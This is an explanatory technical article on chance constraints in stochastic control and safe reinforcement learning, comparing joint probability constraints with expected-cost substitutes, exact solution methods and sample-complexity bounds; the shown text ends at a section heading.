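# Chance constraints in stochastic control and the cost of converting them to expectation constraints

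## What a chance constraint requires

A chance constraint requires a system under random disturbances to satisfy some condition with at least a stated probability. In control engineering and in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and error, the condition usually concerns safety, such as a vehicle avoiding collisions or a medical device keeping a patient's readings within limits. Most such systems are too noisy to guarantee the condition, so the designer states how much risk is acceptable and looks for the controller that performs best within that limit. This search is difficult, so engineers often limit an average cost instead of the probability. The substitute is easier to optimise, but it often yields controllers that perform worse than the original constraint would have allowed. Researchers have proved bounds on this loss and measured it on small problems with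 exact solutions and in learning experiments.

### A robot in a room with hazards

*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) contains a small example with all the parts of a chance-constrained control problem. A robot moves in a square room whose coordinates run from −25 to 25. At each step it chooses a heading and travels 3 units, and then a random disturbance with variance 5 in each coordinate shifts it. The standard deviation is about 2.2 units, so the disturbance is nearly as large as the intended move. The robot starts at (13, 13), and the objective is to minimise the sum of its squared distances from the centre of the room at each step, so the best plan is to head for the centre and stay there. Part of the room is off limits, and the robot has to stay out of it throughout 20 moves with probability at least 0.9.

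The robot's position at step t is the state sₜ, and its heading is the action aₜ. Steps run from 0 to the horizon T, so a trajectory with T = 20 contains 21 states. The permitted part of the room is the safe set, S_safe. Each step brings a reward r(sₜ, aₜ), which in this example is the cost with its sign reversed. A policy π is a rule that chooses the actions, and its performance is the expected total reward

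V(π) = E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ], with the sum over t = 0, …, T.

Control engineers usually minimise costs and reinforcement-learning researchers usually maximise rewards, but the two problems differ only in sign. The robot's next position depends only on its present position, its heading and fresh noise. A model with this property is a Markov decision process (MDP).

Policies differ in what information they use and whether they randomise. A Markov policy uses only the current state and the step number, while a history-dependent policy may also use earlier states and actions. A deterministic policy always gives the same action given the same information. Other policies randomise, either by drawing an action at each step or, in the case of a mixed policy, by drawing one deterministic policy at the start and following it throughout.

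When there is a constraint, a randomised policy can have a lower expected cost than any deterministic policy. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-step example with two actions. The first has cost 0 and always leads to an unsafe state. The second has cost 1 and is safe half the time. Suppose the trajectory must be safe with probability at least 0.25. A deterministic policy must take the second action, so its cost is 1. A policy that chooses between the actions by tossing a fair coin is safe with probability 0.25, and its expected cost is 0.5.

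### Joint, stage-wise and cost-threshold constraints

A joint chance constraint applies to the trajectory as a whole. With an allowed risk of δ, it requires

P(sₜ ∈ S_safe for every t = 0, …, T) ≥ 1 − δ.

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy that meets this condition (1−δ)-safe. If N is the number of unsafe steps in a trajectory, the condition is P(N ≥ 1) ≤ δ, so a trajectory with one unsafe step counts the same as one with fifty.

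A stage-wise chance constraint applies to each step separately:

P(sₜ ∈ S_safe) ≥ 1 − δₜ, for each t = 0, …, T.

Stage-wise and joint constraints can differ greatly over a long trajectory. Suppose that a robot has a 1% risk at each of 100 steps and that the risks are independent. It satisfies a stage-wise constraint with δₜ = 0.01, but its probability of completing all 100 steps safely is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the risk over the trajectory is about 63%. To reduce that risk to 1%, the designer would have to cut the risk at each step to about 0.01%. Without independence, the trajectory risk could be far lower or higher. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, draw the same distinction for optimisation in general, where the separate conditions are called individual chance constraints. They note that individual constraints are easier to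 handle but less expressive than joint constraints.

Engineers still have a good reason to use stage-wise constraints when a system runs indefinitely, because a joint constraint usually cannot be satisfied over an infinite horizon. If the safe set is bounded and the noise is Gaussian, a large enough disturbance is always possible, so at every step the robot has at least some fixed probability p > 0 of leaving the safe set, wherever it is and whatever it does. Its probability of staying safe for k steps is therefore at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls to zero as k grows. With p = 0.001, the bound is about 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 0.005% after 10,000. Schmid and colleagues connect this fact with the popularity of stage-wise constraints in model predictive control, which plans a short way ahead and replans at every step. For tasks that end, they consider a guarantee on the entire trajectory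 more meaningful. The argument also fails if the robot can reach a place where no disturbance can move it out of the safe set, such as a docking station.

Some harms accumulate, and a single bad step matters less than the sum. Let c(sₜ, aₜ) ≥ 0 be a safety cost, separate from the reward, and let C = Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ) be its total over the trajectory. A cost-threshold chance constraint requires

P(C > d) ≤ δ,

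where d is the limit on the total. A designer might use it for the heat that builds up in a motor. Finance has an equivalent notion, value at risk, which is the smallest level that the cost stays at or below with probability at least 1 − δ. As Geng and Xie point out for individual chance constraints, a limit on the probability is the same thing as a limit on the value at risk; here, the value at risk of C must not exceed d. The zero-risk case, in which the total stays within its limit with probability 1, is among the seven formulations that Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review. The joint constraint is also a special case: set c = 1 in unsafe states, c = 0 elsewhere and d = 0, and C > d means that the trajectory had at least one unsafe step.

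None of these constraints restricts what happens in the trajectories that are allowed to fail. This matters little when violations are reversible. Schmid and colleagues give the example of a building that warms to 26 °C in summer when it should be at 23 °C. The temperature can return to its range, and trading some discomfort for lower bills is reasonable. They contrast this with an airline, which has no interest in the fuel saved on a flight that crashes. They also simulated a delivery robot that had to reach its target safely with probability 0.6 at the lowest actuation cost. The standard optimal policy sometimes abandoned the delivery, because a failed run had a low actuation cost, and otherwise took a long, safe route. When they minimised only the cost of successful deliveries, the average cost of those deliveries over 1,000 simulations fell from 21.8 to 19.7. With either objective, a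 designer who sets δ should expect the optimiser to use the allowed risk.

### Limits on an expected cost

The usual alternative to a chance constraint limits an average. An expected-cost constraint requires

E[C] = E[ Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ b

for some limit b. Many versions multiply the cost at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so that later costs count for less. An MDP with such a constraint is a constrained MDP.

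A constrained MDP is easy to solve when the model is known and the numbers of states and actions are finite and moderate. The reason is that the expected cost depends on a policy only through how often, on average, the system visits each state and takes each action there. Write ζ(s, a) for that frequency, discounted if the costs are. The expected cost is then

Σ ζ(s, a) c(s, a), with the sum over all states and actions,

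which is linear in ζ, and so is the expected reward. The lecture notes *Linear programming formulation* (updated in 2026) set this out for discounted problems. With n states and m actions there are n × m unknown frequencies. They have to be non-negative and to satisfy n linear balance equations, one per state, which equate the flow into the state with the flow out of it. The cost limit adds one more linear inequality. Standard software can solve the resulting linear program, and the policy follows by division: in state s, take action a with probability ζ(s, a) divided by the sum of ζ over all actions in s.

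The linear program also shows that an optimal policy needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions. If a linear program with k constraints has an optimum, it has an optimal solution with at most k positive entries. Without the cost limit there are n constraints, so when every state has a positive frequency, each state has exactly one action with a positive entry and the policy is deterministic. The cost limit adds one constraint, which allows one more positive entry and therefore a second action in one state.

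The joint chance constraint does not fit this scheme, because the frequency of visits to unsafe states does not determine how those visits are spread over trajectories. Consider a robot that can step into and out of a hazard at will during a run of 100 steps, and three policies for it:

| Policy | Risk at each step | Expected number of unsafe steps | Risk over the trajectory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
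| Enter the hazard once in every run, at a step drawn at random | 1% | 1 | 100% |
| Enter with probability 1% at each step, independently | 1% | 1 | about 63% |
| Spend all 100 steps in the hazard in 1% of runs, and never enter it in the others | 1% | 1 | 1% |

All three policies satisfy E[N] ≤ 1 and a stage-wise constraint at 1%, but only the policy that confines its violations to 1% of runs satisfies a joint constraint with δ = 0.01. Which policy is preferable depends on the harm. Entering a staircase once is as bad as entering it a hundred times, so a robot that does so in every run is useless. In a patch of strong sunlight that slowly heats the electronics, a single step may do nothing, while 100 in a row may destroy the robot. Chen and colleagues criticize constrained MDPs using a case like the staircase. They point out that an expected-cost limit can be met even when every trajectory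 contains violations, as long as the amount of violation stays under the threshold, whereas in autonomous driving a single collision is unacceptable.

### Early history

Chance constraints came out of industrial planning. Geng and Xie trace the first chance-constrained program to *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958), which dealt with scheduling heating-oil production when a refiner has to maintain minimum supplies despite uncertain weather and demand. In 1959, Charnes and Cooper published *Chance-Constrained Programming*, a general method for planning over time under uncertainty that already involved sequential decision rules. Their method was to find the best probability distributions first and then approximate them with decision rules of a prescribed form. *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (Charnes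 and Cooper, 1963) described the approach as permitting violations up to specified probability limits, and gave conditions under which a problem without random elements can replace the original.

In *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965), Miller and Wagner considered constraints on the joint probability of several random events. They showed that, under certain restrictions, such a problem also becomes deterministic, though nonlinear.

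The theory of constrained MDPs developed separately. In the standard reference, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), Altman characterised the visit frequencies that policies can achieve and so reduced the problem to a linear program. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning later adopted this framework widely. Wachi and colleagues attribute its appeal to the expected cost having the same form as the expected reward. Given a Lagrange multiplier λ, a learning algorithm can subtract λ times the cost from the reward at each step and then proceed as if there were no constraint. Two well-known algorithms, constrained policy optimization (2017) and reward-constrained policy optimization (2019), use the expected-cost form. Joint chance constraints remained more common in control theory, but even there most researchers have relied on approximations or special assumptions because direct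 optimisation is hard.

### Conservative conversions and the performance loss

A designer who wants the guarantee of a chance constraint and the convenience of a constrained MDP can try to choose the cost c and the limit b so that every policy that meets the MDP's constraint also meets the chance constraint. A conversion with this property is conservative. Geng and Xie call it a safe approximation.

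The robot with the 100-step run shows that a conversion can make a constraint too loose or too strict. Suppose the original requirement is a joint constraint with δ = 0.01. Replacing it with E[N] ≤ 1 is not conservative, because a policy that spends one step of every run in the hazard meets the new limit but has a trajectory risk of 100%. E[N] ≤ 0.01 is conservative, because by the union bound the probability of at least one unsafe step is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step, which equals E[N]. But this limit also excludes a policy that spends 1% of its runs entirely in the hazard and never enters it in the others. That policy has a trajectory risk of exactly 1%, which the original constraint allows, and an expected number of unsafe steps of 1, which is 100 times the new limit.

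Excluding admissible policies can only lower the best attainable value. Let V* be the highest performance among policies that meet the chance constraint, and V̂ the highest among policies that meet the conservative conversion. The performance loss is

V* − V̂ ≥ 0.

Converting the chance constraint to an expectation constraint loses no performance when some optimal policy for the original problem also satisfies the expectation constraint. In the worst case, some policies satisfy the chance constraint but none satisfy the expectation constraint, so the converted problem gives the designer no controller.

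Geng and Xie call a solution conservative if its probability of violation is far below the allowed one, or if its objective value is far worse than the optimum. A solution can meet one condition without the other. Suppose a controller runs at a risk of 0.1% when 1% is allowed. If the route through the room with the best objective value is also nearly the safest, using the remaining risk would improve the objective very little. If a shortcut runs along the edge of a hazard, leaving that risk unused can make the objective much worse. The performance loss therefore can't be determined from a measured violation rate below δ alone, because it also depends on how much reward the system could gain by taking more risk.

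## Why direct optimisation is hard, and what an exact solution looks like

Measuring the performance loss V* − V̂ requires knowing V*, which means solving the problem that designers use conversions to avoid. Schmid and colleagues published an exact solution for joint constraints in 2023, and wrote that no earlier method gave policies that were both provably optimal and easy to compute. Direct optimisation is hard for partly computational and partly statistical reasons, several of which depend on how the problem is formulated.

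### Computing the probability of a safe run

The probability of a safe trajectory depends on all the disturbances together. The robot in the square room makes 20 moves, each with a random shift in two coordinates, so the probability is an integral over 40 variables. Dividing each variable into only ten intervals would give 10⁴⁰ cells. Geng and Xie cite a proof that this kind of integration is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm for it whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. One can instead simulate the policy many times and count the failures, but this gives only an estimate.

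In a Markov decision process, the large integral splits into small ones. For a fixed Markov policy, let Wₜ(s) be the probability of being safe from step t to step T, given that the state at step t is s. At the last step, W_T(s) is 1 if s is safe and 0 otherwise. At earlier steps,

Wₜ(s) = E[ Wₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ = s ] if s is safe, and 0 otherwise.

Working backwards from step T replaces one integral over 40 variables with 20 rounds of integrals over two. The difficulty therefore depends much more on the number of state variables than on the length of the trajectory. Schmid and colleagues used this method for the room on a grid of 50 × 50 cells. For a drone with 12 state variables, the same resolution would require 50¹² cells, or about 2 × 10²⁰.

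### The shape of the feasible set

Optimisation is much easier when the feasible set is convex, meaning that every weighted average of two feasible solutions is also feasible. Suppose a hazard lies between a robot and its goal, and the designer fixes the whole sequence of headings in advance, which is open-loop control. Passing the hazard on either side is safe, but averaging the left and right sequences sends the robot straight through it. The safe plans form two separate groups, and a search that starts with a plan on the left will usually miss a better one on the right.

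A chance constraint can make the feasible set non-convex even when there is no obstacle to go around. Suppose a storm will hit either the east or the west wall of a building, with equal probability, and the building survives if the wall that is hit has at least one unit of reinforcement. If the building must survive with probability at least 0.5, one unit on either wall is enough. The average of these two solutions puts half a unit on each wall, and the building then fails in both storms. Geng and Xie note that the feasible set is often non-convex even when the condition is convex in the decision for each fixed outcome of the random variables.

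Direct optimisation is hard partly because it requires choosing which outcomes may violate the constraint. With 100 equally likely scenarios and δ = 0.05, there are about 75 million ways to choose the five that may fail. Geng and Xie report that chance-constrained optimisation is strongly NP-hard in general and that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even an approximate solution whose cost is within a constant factor of the optimum.

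The best-known easy case is a single linear condition with Gaussian noise. If X has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then P(X ≤ e) ≥ 1 − δ is equivalent to

μ + Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) σ ≤ e,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For δ = 0.05 the multiplier is 1.645. In the room, where σ is about 2.2, the robot has to aim at least 3.7 units short of a straight wall to stay on the right side of it with probability 0.95 on its next move. For δ ≤ 0.5, conditions of this form lead to an optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. With several walls or several steps, the joint probability involves several correlated variables, and this formula no longer applies. Some other distributions also give a convex feasible set, but the probability itself remains hard to compute.

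### A constraint that depends on the past

Dynamic programming solves an MDP backwards from the last step. At each state it finds the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected future value. This works because the objective is a sum of terms that each depend on one state and one action. Putting a price λ on failure gives the objective

Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ · 1{N ≥ 1},

where the last term equals λ if the trajectory has at least one unsafe step. That term depends on all the states at once, so the backward calculation does not apply.

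The dependence on the past also affects which policies are optimal. Suppose two robots are at the same place and the same step, but one has already passed through a hazard. Its trajectory has failed, so further caution cannot reduce its risk, while the other robot can still avoid failure. Their best actions may differ, but a policy that uses only the position and the step number cannot treat them differently. Schmid and colleagues regard this dependence on the past as the only obstacle specific to joint constraints, since the integrals and the non-convexity also arise for stage-wise constraints.

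### Learning from sampled runs

When the model is unknown, reinforcement-learning algorithms usually adjust the parameters θ of a policy by following a gradient that they estimate from sampled trajectories. For the expected reward and the expected cost, the formulas are standard. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they believe to be the first explicit formula for the probability of safety. Let G be 1 if the whole trajectory is safe and 0 otherwise. For a robot that starts in a safe state,

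∇ P(safe) = E[ G · Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ], with the sum over t = 0, …, T − 1.

They prove it recursively, step by step, but there is a shorter argument. The probability of a trajectory is a product of action probabilities, which depend on θ, and transition probabilities, which do not. Since the gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum, the transition terms drop out. A learner can therefore estimate the gradient without knowing the model. The vector ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) is called the score of the action. Moving θ in this direction makes the action more likely, so following the gradient makes the actions in safe runs more likely.

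The estimate from a single run is very noisy. If the run is unsafe at any step, G is 0 and the run contributes nothing to the safety gradient, as Chen and colleagues point out. If the run is safe, the estimate is the sum of all T scores. Given the past, each score has mean zero because the action probabilities add up to one. Scores at different steps are therefore uncorrelated, so the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, which grows in proportion to T when those variances are similar.

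Suppose a policy takes a risky action with probability θ at each of 100 steps, each risky action causes a failure with probability 0.0002, and θ is 0.5. The trajectory risk is about 1%, and the derivative of the safety probability with respect to θ is about −0.02. Each score is either 2 or −2, so the sum of 100 scores has a standard deviation of 20. Almost every run is safe, so the estimate from one run has nearly the same standard deviation, about 1,000 times the size of the derivative. To reduce the standard error to 0.01, half the size of the derivative, the learner needs about 4 million runs. With 1,000 steps and the same trajectory risk, it needs about 40 million.

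Multiplying the scores by G − 1 instead of G does not change the average, because the scores have mean zero, but it greatly reduces the noise. Safe runs then contribute exactly zero, so only the 1% of runs that fail add noise. In the example, the number of runs needed falls from 4 million to about 40,000, although it still grows in proportion to the horizon.

In their later paper, Chen and colleagues proposed a different improvement, which replaces G at each step with the estimated probability of staying safe from then on, if the run has been safe so far. A run that fails late then still provides information about its earlier steps. They proved that this lowers the variance of the weights on the scores but, as they acknowledge, the proof leaves out the scores themselves. In the example, the probability of staying safe is between 0.99 and 1 at every step, so the noise from the scores would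 hardly change. Subtracting the average of this probability over the two actions would remove nearly all of that noise. But the learner would then need to estimate a difference of 0.0002 between two probabilities, which takes many failures.

Checking a finished policy takes many runs for a related reason. If the true risk is δ, the probability of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − δ)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that the risk is below δ, one needs (1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≈ 3/δ. This requires 299 runs without a failure for δ = 0.01 and 2,995 for δ = 0.001. If one run fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7/δ. The count starts again whenever training changes the policy. An expectation constraint has the same problem if its cost is zero in every safe run, because the estimate then depends on the same rare failures. It can help if the designer chooses a cost that also rises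 in near misses.

### The violation flag and the exact solution

Of these obstacles, the dependence on the past is the easiest to remove. Schmid and colleagues add one bit to the state, the violation flag zₜ. It is 0 as long as the trajectory has been safe and changes permanently to 1 at the first unsafe state. The new state (sₜ, zₜ) is again Markov, because the next flag depends only on the present flag and the next position. At the last step the flag shows whether the run failed, so the trajectory risk of a policy is

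R(π) = P(N ≥ 1) = E[z_T].

For a fixed price λ, the designer now maximises V(π) − λR(π). Up to a constant, this is the same as paying a reward of λ at the end of every clean run, and dynamic programming solves it directly. In the notation used here, the recursion is

J_T(s, z) = maxₐ r(s, a) + λ(1 − z),

Jₜ(s, z) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + E[ Jₜ₊₁(s′, z′) | s, a ] }, for t = T − 1, …, 0,

where s′ is the next position and z′ the next flag. The maximising actions form a deterministic policy that uses the position, the flag and the step number. The price λ is the amount of reward that justifies a failed run. If a shortcut brings 30 more units of reward and raises the trajectory risk by 5 percentage points, the policy takes it when λ is below 600 and avoids it when λ is above 600.

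Once the flag is 1, the run can no longer earn the reward of λ, so the policy maximises only the ordinary reward. This part of the solution does not depend on λ, so the computer has to calculate it only once. In the room, a robot that has entered the forbidden area carries on through it if that route to the centre earns the most ordinary reward. Schmid and colleagues call such behaviour controversial for many applications. The formulation suits tasks that restart after every run and in which a second violation does no further harm.

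It remains to find the right price. Schmid and colleagues begin with two checks. If even the safest policy has a risk above δ, the problem has no solution. If the policy with the highest reward already has a risk of at most δ, the constraint makes no difference. Otherwise the right price lies between 0 and

λ₀ = (V_max − V_safest) / (δ − R_safest),

where V_max is the highest reward without the constraint, and V_safest and R_safest are the reward and the risk of the safest policy. A higher price never leads to a riskier policy, so the designer can find the right price by bisection. One tries the price in the middle of the interval, solves the recursion and computes the risk. If the risk is above δ, the right price is in the upper half, and otherwise it is in the lower half.

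The bisection usually ends with two policies rather than one. As λ rises, the best deterministic policy can change abruptly, and its risk may jump over δ. Let π₁ be the policy for the lower end of the final interval, λ₁, with risk R₁ > δ, and let π₂ be the policy for the upper end, λ₂, with risk R₂ ≤ δ. The designer combines them in a mixed policy, which draws π₂ with probability

p = (R₁ − δ) / (R₁ − R₂).

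If the risks are 14% and 8% and δ is 10%, then p = 2/3, and the mixed policy has a risk of exactly 10%. After M bisections, its shortfall from the optimum satisfies

V* − V(π_mix) ≤ p(1 − p)(λ₂ − λ₁)(R₁ − R₂) ≤ ¼ · 2⁻ᴹ · λ₀.

The proof starts from the fact that π₁ maximises V − λ₁R, so the optimal policy cannot achieve a higher value of V − λ₁R. Since the optimal policy's risk is at most δ, V* ≤ V(π₁) − λ₁(R₁ − δ). In the same way, V* ≤ V(π₂) + λ₂(δ − R₂). Averaging the two inequalities with weights 1 − p and p gives the first bound. The second follows because p(1 − p) is at most ¼, the risks differ by at most 1, and each bisection halves the interval of λ values. With λ₀ = 10,000, 30 bisections guarantee an error below 0.000003. The algorithm uses the first bound to decide when to stop. That bound can be much smaller, and in one version of the room example it fell below 10⁻⁶ after 20 bisections.

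The solution is not fully exact when positions are continuous, because the computer has to approximate them, here with the 50 × 50 grid and eight headings. The guarantee covers only the error from the bisection, not the error from this approximation. The method also requires a model of the system and a state small enough for such a grid. Within these limits, it gives the true V*, a baseline for judging any conversion.

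### When the feasible set is convex

With the flag in the state, the joint chance constraint becomes an expected-cost constraint. Charge a cost of 1 at the moment when the flag changes from 0 to 1 (or at the start, if the first state is already unsafe) and nothing at any other time. The total cost C is then 1 in a failed run and 0 in a clean one, so

E[C] = P(N ≥ 1),

and the joint constraint is E[C] ≤ δ, with nothing lost in the translation. The linear program for constrained MDPs therefore applies to the enlarged state. For the room, with 2,500 cells, two values of the flag, 21 steps and eight headings, it has up to 840,000 unknown frequencies, which is large but far from 10⁴⁰.

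With the flag, one can count first entries into the hazard separately from later ones, and the expected number of first entries equals the trajectory risk. This is consistent with the earlier example, where three policies had the same visit frequencies but very different risks, because those frequencies ignored the history.

The constraint is also convex over mixed policies. If a designer draws one policy with probability w and another with probability 1 − w, the risk of the mixture is w times the first policy's risk plus 1 − w times the second's, so a mixture of two policies that meet the constraint also meets it. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) describes the feasible set of a chance constraint as generally non-convex, which is a common description. Both statements are correct because they concern different ways of blending two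 policies.

A robot can pass a pillar by going left twice or right twice, but it collides if it makes one move in each direction. The policies "always left" and "always right" are therefore both safe. If the designer tosses a coin once to choose between them, the robot never collides. If the designer averages their action probabilities, the robot tosses a coin at each step and collides half the time. If the designer averages the headings as numbers, the robot hits the pillar every time. The feasible set is convex under the first way of combining policies but not under the other two.

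Most practical methods use one of the other two descriptions. Some predictive controllers optimise a single sequence of inputs, and Schmid and colleagues suggest that mixing several such sequences could restore convexity. In reinforcement learning the policy is often a neural network, and averaging the weights of two networks can produce a policy that behaves like neither. The same problem arises when the constraint limits an expected cost, so non-convexity in the weights is a poor argument for replacing a joint chance constraint with an expectation constraint.

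The duality gap is the difference between V* and the value given by the best Lagrange multiplier λ. Convexity also makes this gap zero over mixed policies with the flag. For policies that see only the current state, without the flag, Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap but do not show that it is zero.

### Why randomising helps

A deterministic choice often leaves part of the allowed risk unused, as in the earlier one-step example, where choosing by coin toss halved the cost. *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) extends this observation to continuous states and actions and shows that randomising between two actions in each state is enough for an optimal policy.

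Their constraint is stricter than the one considered so far. From every safe state, at any time, the system must remain safe for the next T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. The system runs indefinitely, and its reward is discounted. Suppose it takes action a in state s and follows the optimal policy afterwards. Let Q(s, a) be the expected discounted reward, and let F(s, a) be the probability that the next T steps are safe. By their first theorem, the optimal policy draws its action in state s from a probability distribution that maximises the average of Q, subject to the average of F being at least 1 − δ. The theorem does not by itself provide a way to compute the optimal policy, because Q and F depend on that policy.

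Under mild continuity conditions, the second theorem reduces the distribution to two actions. To see why, we can plot each action as a point in the plane, with F on the horizontal axis and Q on the vertical. Randomising over actions can reach every point in the convex hull of these points, the smallest convex region that contains them all. The best admissible point lies on the upper edge of that region, and every point on the edge is either an action or a mixture of two.

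Suppose δ = 0.01, a cautious action has F = 0.999 and Q = 5, and a bold action has F = 0.95 and Q = 9. The bold action is too risky to take every time, so the best value without randomising is 5. Taking the cautious action about 82% of the time gives an average F of exactly 0.99 and raises the average Q to about 5.73. On a plot of Q against F, a third action with F = 0.99 and Q = 5.5 would lie below the line between the first two, and the optimal policy would never use it. If its Q were 7, it would lie above the line, and the robot could take it every time.

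By the third theorem, some deterministic policy is optimal when δ = 0. The average of F must then be 1, so every action the policy takes must have F = 1 (apart from actions with total probability zero), and the policy can always take the best of them. Randomising is therefore useful only when the constraint allows some risk.

Shen and colleagues must randomise separately in each state because their constraint applies from every safe state. Schmid and colleagues' joint constraint applies once, to the whole trajectory, so one random draw at the start is enough. Shen and colleagues prove a similar result for parameterised policies when the constraint holds on average over the starting states. The best mixture then needs only two sets of parameters and a fixed probability of choosing between them. This mixture is strictly better than any single set over a range of δ in which the best deterministic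 value is a strictly convex function of δ, because a straight line between two points on such a curve lies above it. They also trained two-action policies in simulation.

Not every designer will want to randomise. In the mixture of policies with risks of 14% and 8%, a third of the runs use the 14% policy, which violates the 10% limit on its own. The guarantee holds before the policy is drawn, so someone who depends on one particular run may object if the draw selects the riskier policy.

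### Limits on a total cost

A cost-threshold constraint, P(C > d) ≤ δ, requires more than one bit of memory, because the best action depends on how much cost the run has already accumulated. This makes the problem hard even without noise. For example, a robot might pass 50 sites in a fixed order and be able to collect a sample at each, with a known value and a known energy cost. A deterministic policy that meets the constraint must keep the total cost within d, so finding the best one means finding the most valuable set of samples within that limit. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. If collecting every sample would exceed the limit, the best mixed policy collects them all in a fraction δ of the runs and the most valuable set within the limit in the rest, so finding it still requires solving the knapsack problem.

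Xu and Mannor (2011), in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, proved that it is NP-hard to maximise the probability that a policy's total performance reaches a given target, and that the version with that probability as a constraint is also NP-hard. They also gave pseudo-polynomial algorithms for both, whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the numbers in the problem, but not with the number of digits needed to write them. In the knapsack example with whole-number costs and a budget of 1,000, an exact solution only needs to track 1,001 possible remaining amounts. Each extra digit of precision multiplies that number by about ten. The joint constraint is easier in this respect, because the flag only doubles the number of states.

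Lu and Yi use the remaining budget for problems with an infinite horizon and a discounted cost, where the constraint is

P( Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) > d ) ≤ δ,

with each c between 0 and 1. They first cut the trajectory off after H steps, with H large enough that all later costs together add up to at most a small allowance τ. They then measure costs in units of η. The starting budget is (d − τ)/η rounded down, and the charge for an action at step h is γʰc/η rounded up. Both roundings err on the side of caution, so a run that stays within the rounded budget also meets the original limit.

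Let q(s, b, h) be the probability that the budget runs out by step H, given the state s and the remaining budget b at step h. For a deterministic policy that takes action a in this situation,

q(s, b, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′, b′, h + 1), with the sum over next states s′,

where b′ is the budget after the charge for a. At step H, q is 1 if the budget has run out and 0 otherwise. This is the calculation of the safety probability again, with a count of the remaining budget in place of the flag.

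The table can become very large. For γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, H is 922. If d = 10 and η = 0.0001, the table has about 92 million entries for each original state. A coarser unit saves memory but makes the test stricter, because rounding can add as much as η at every step. With η = 0.01, rounding could use up to 9.2 of the budget of 10.

When the transition probabilities are unknown, Lu and Yi estimate them with a simulator that returns a random next state for any chosen state and action. For each state-action pair, they construct a set of plausible transition distributions and compute q with the worst distribution in the set at every step. If the sets contain the true distributions, the result is at least as high as the true risk for every policy. The same samples can therefore be used to check any number of policies, whereas 3/δ clean runs support a conclusion only about the policy that produced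 them.

With |S| states, |A| actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the total number of samples that this method needs is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

|S| |A| · [ 1 / ((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1 / ((1 − γ)ρ²) ].

The algorithm then returns, with high probability, a policy that satisfies the original chance constraint. Its reward is within ε (plus any planner error) of the reward of the best deterministic policy in the planner's class whose rounded risk is at most δ − ρ. The margin ρ is needed because no finite sample can distinguish a risk of exactly δ from one slightly above it. An earlier bound by the same two researchers and Chenye Wu grew with the square of the number of states and with (1 − γ)⁻⁴.

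Lu and Yi also prove a lower bound of the same form. Any algorithm that achieves this goal with probability at least 2/3 on every such problem needs, in the worst case, at least a constant times the expression above. The first term is the usual requirement for learning a good policy in an unconstrained discounted MDP, and the second is the additional requirement for certifying safety close to the limit. For γ = 0.99, ε = 0.5 and ρ = 0.01, the two terms are 4 million and 1 million per state-action pair, so the chance constraint adds a quarter to the first term. The second term grows at least as fast as 1/δ² as δ shrinks, because the margin cannot exceed δ, and for δ = 0.001 it is at least 100 million.

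These bounds count samples and leave out computing time. The upper bound assumes that each action can lead to only a small, fixed number of next states, which is unrealistic for a robot under continuous noise on a fine grid. It also assumes a planning oracle, a solver that takes the estimated model and returns a nearly optimal policy among the deterministic policies that pass the safety test. The solver must use two models at once, because the algorithm computes rewards from the estimated probabilities and risks from the worst plausible ones. Lu and Yi do not claim that such a solver runs in polynomial time, and they show that finding the best deterministic policy exactly under a discounted chance constraint is NP-hard.

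## Replacing the probability with an expected number of violations

The exact methods require a model of the system and a state space small enough to tabulate. Designers who lack either often limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead of the probability of a violation. This is an ordinary expected-cost constraint, with a cost of 1 in every unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, so any algorithm for constrained MDPs can handle it without adding a flag to the state to record whether a violation has occurred.

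### Why the conversion is conservative

Let 1{N ≥ 1} be 1 if a trajectory has at least one unsafe step and 0 otherwise. Since N is a whole number, every trajectory satisfies

1{N ≥ 1} ≤ N.

The two sides are equal when there are no unsafe steps or exactly one, and the right side is larger when there are more. Averaging over trajectories gives

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] = Σₜ P(sₜ ∉ S_safe), with the sum over t = 0, …, T.

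This is the union bound applied to the steps of a trajectory, so any policy with E[N] ≤ δ has a trajectory risk of at most δ. The conversion applies widely because the proof requires no assumptions about the noise, the dynamics or the independence of the steps.

Papers on reinforcement learning often state the same condition as a fraction of time. The share of a trajectory's T + 1 states that are safe is 1 − N/(T + 1), so E[N] ≤ δ is equivalent to

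E[safe fraction] ≥ 1 − δ/(T + 1).

Chen and colleagues use this form and cite earlier work by Paternain and others for the proof that it implies the joint constraint. They see the 0–1 cost as advantageous because it is the same for every problem, whereas other safety costs need tuning. The division by T + 1 is essential. In the room with 21 states and δ = 0.1, the robot must spend at least 99.5% of its time in the permitted area on average. If the designer required only 90%, the robot could spend an average of 2.1 steps per run in the forbidden area, and every run could contain a violation.

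### The mean violation length

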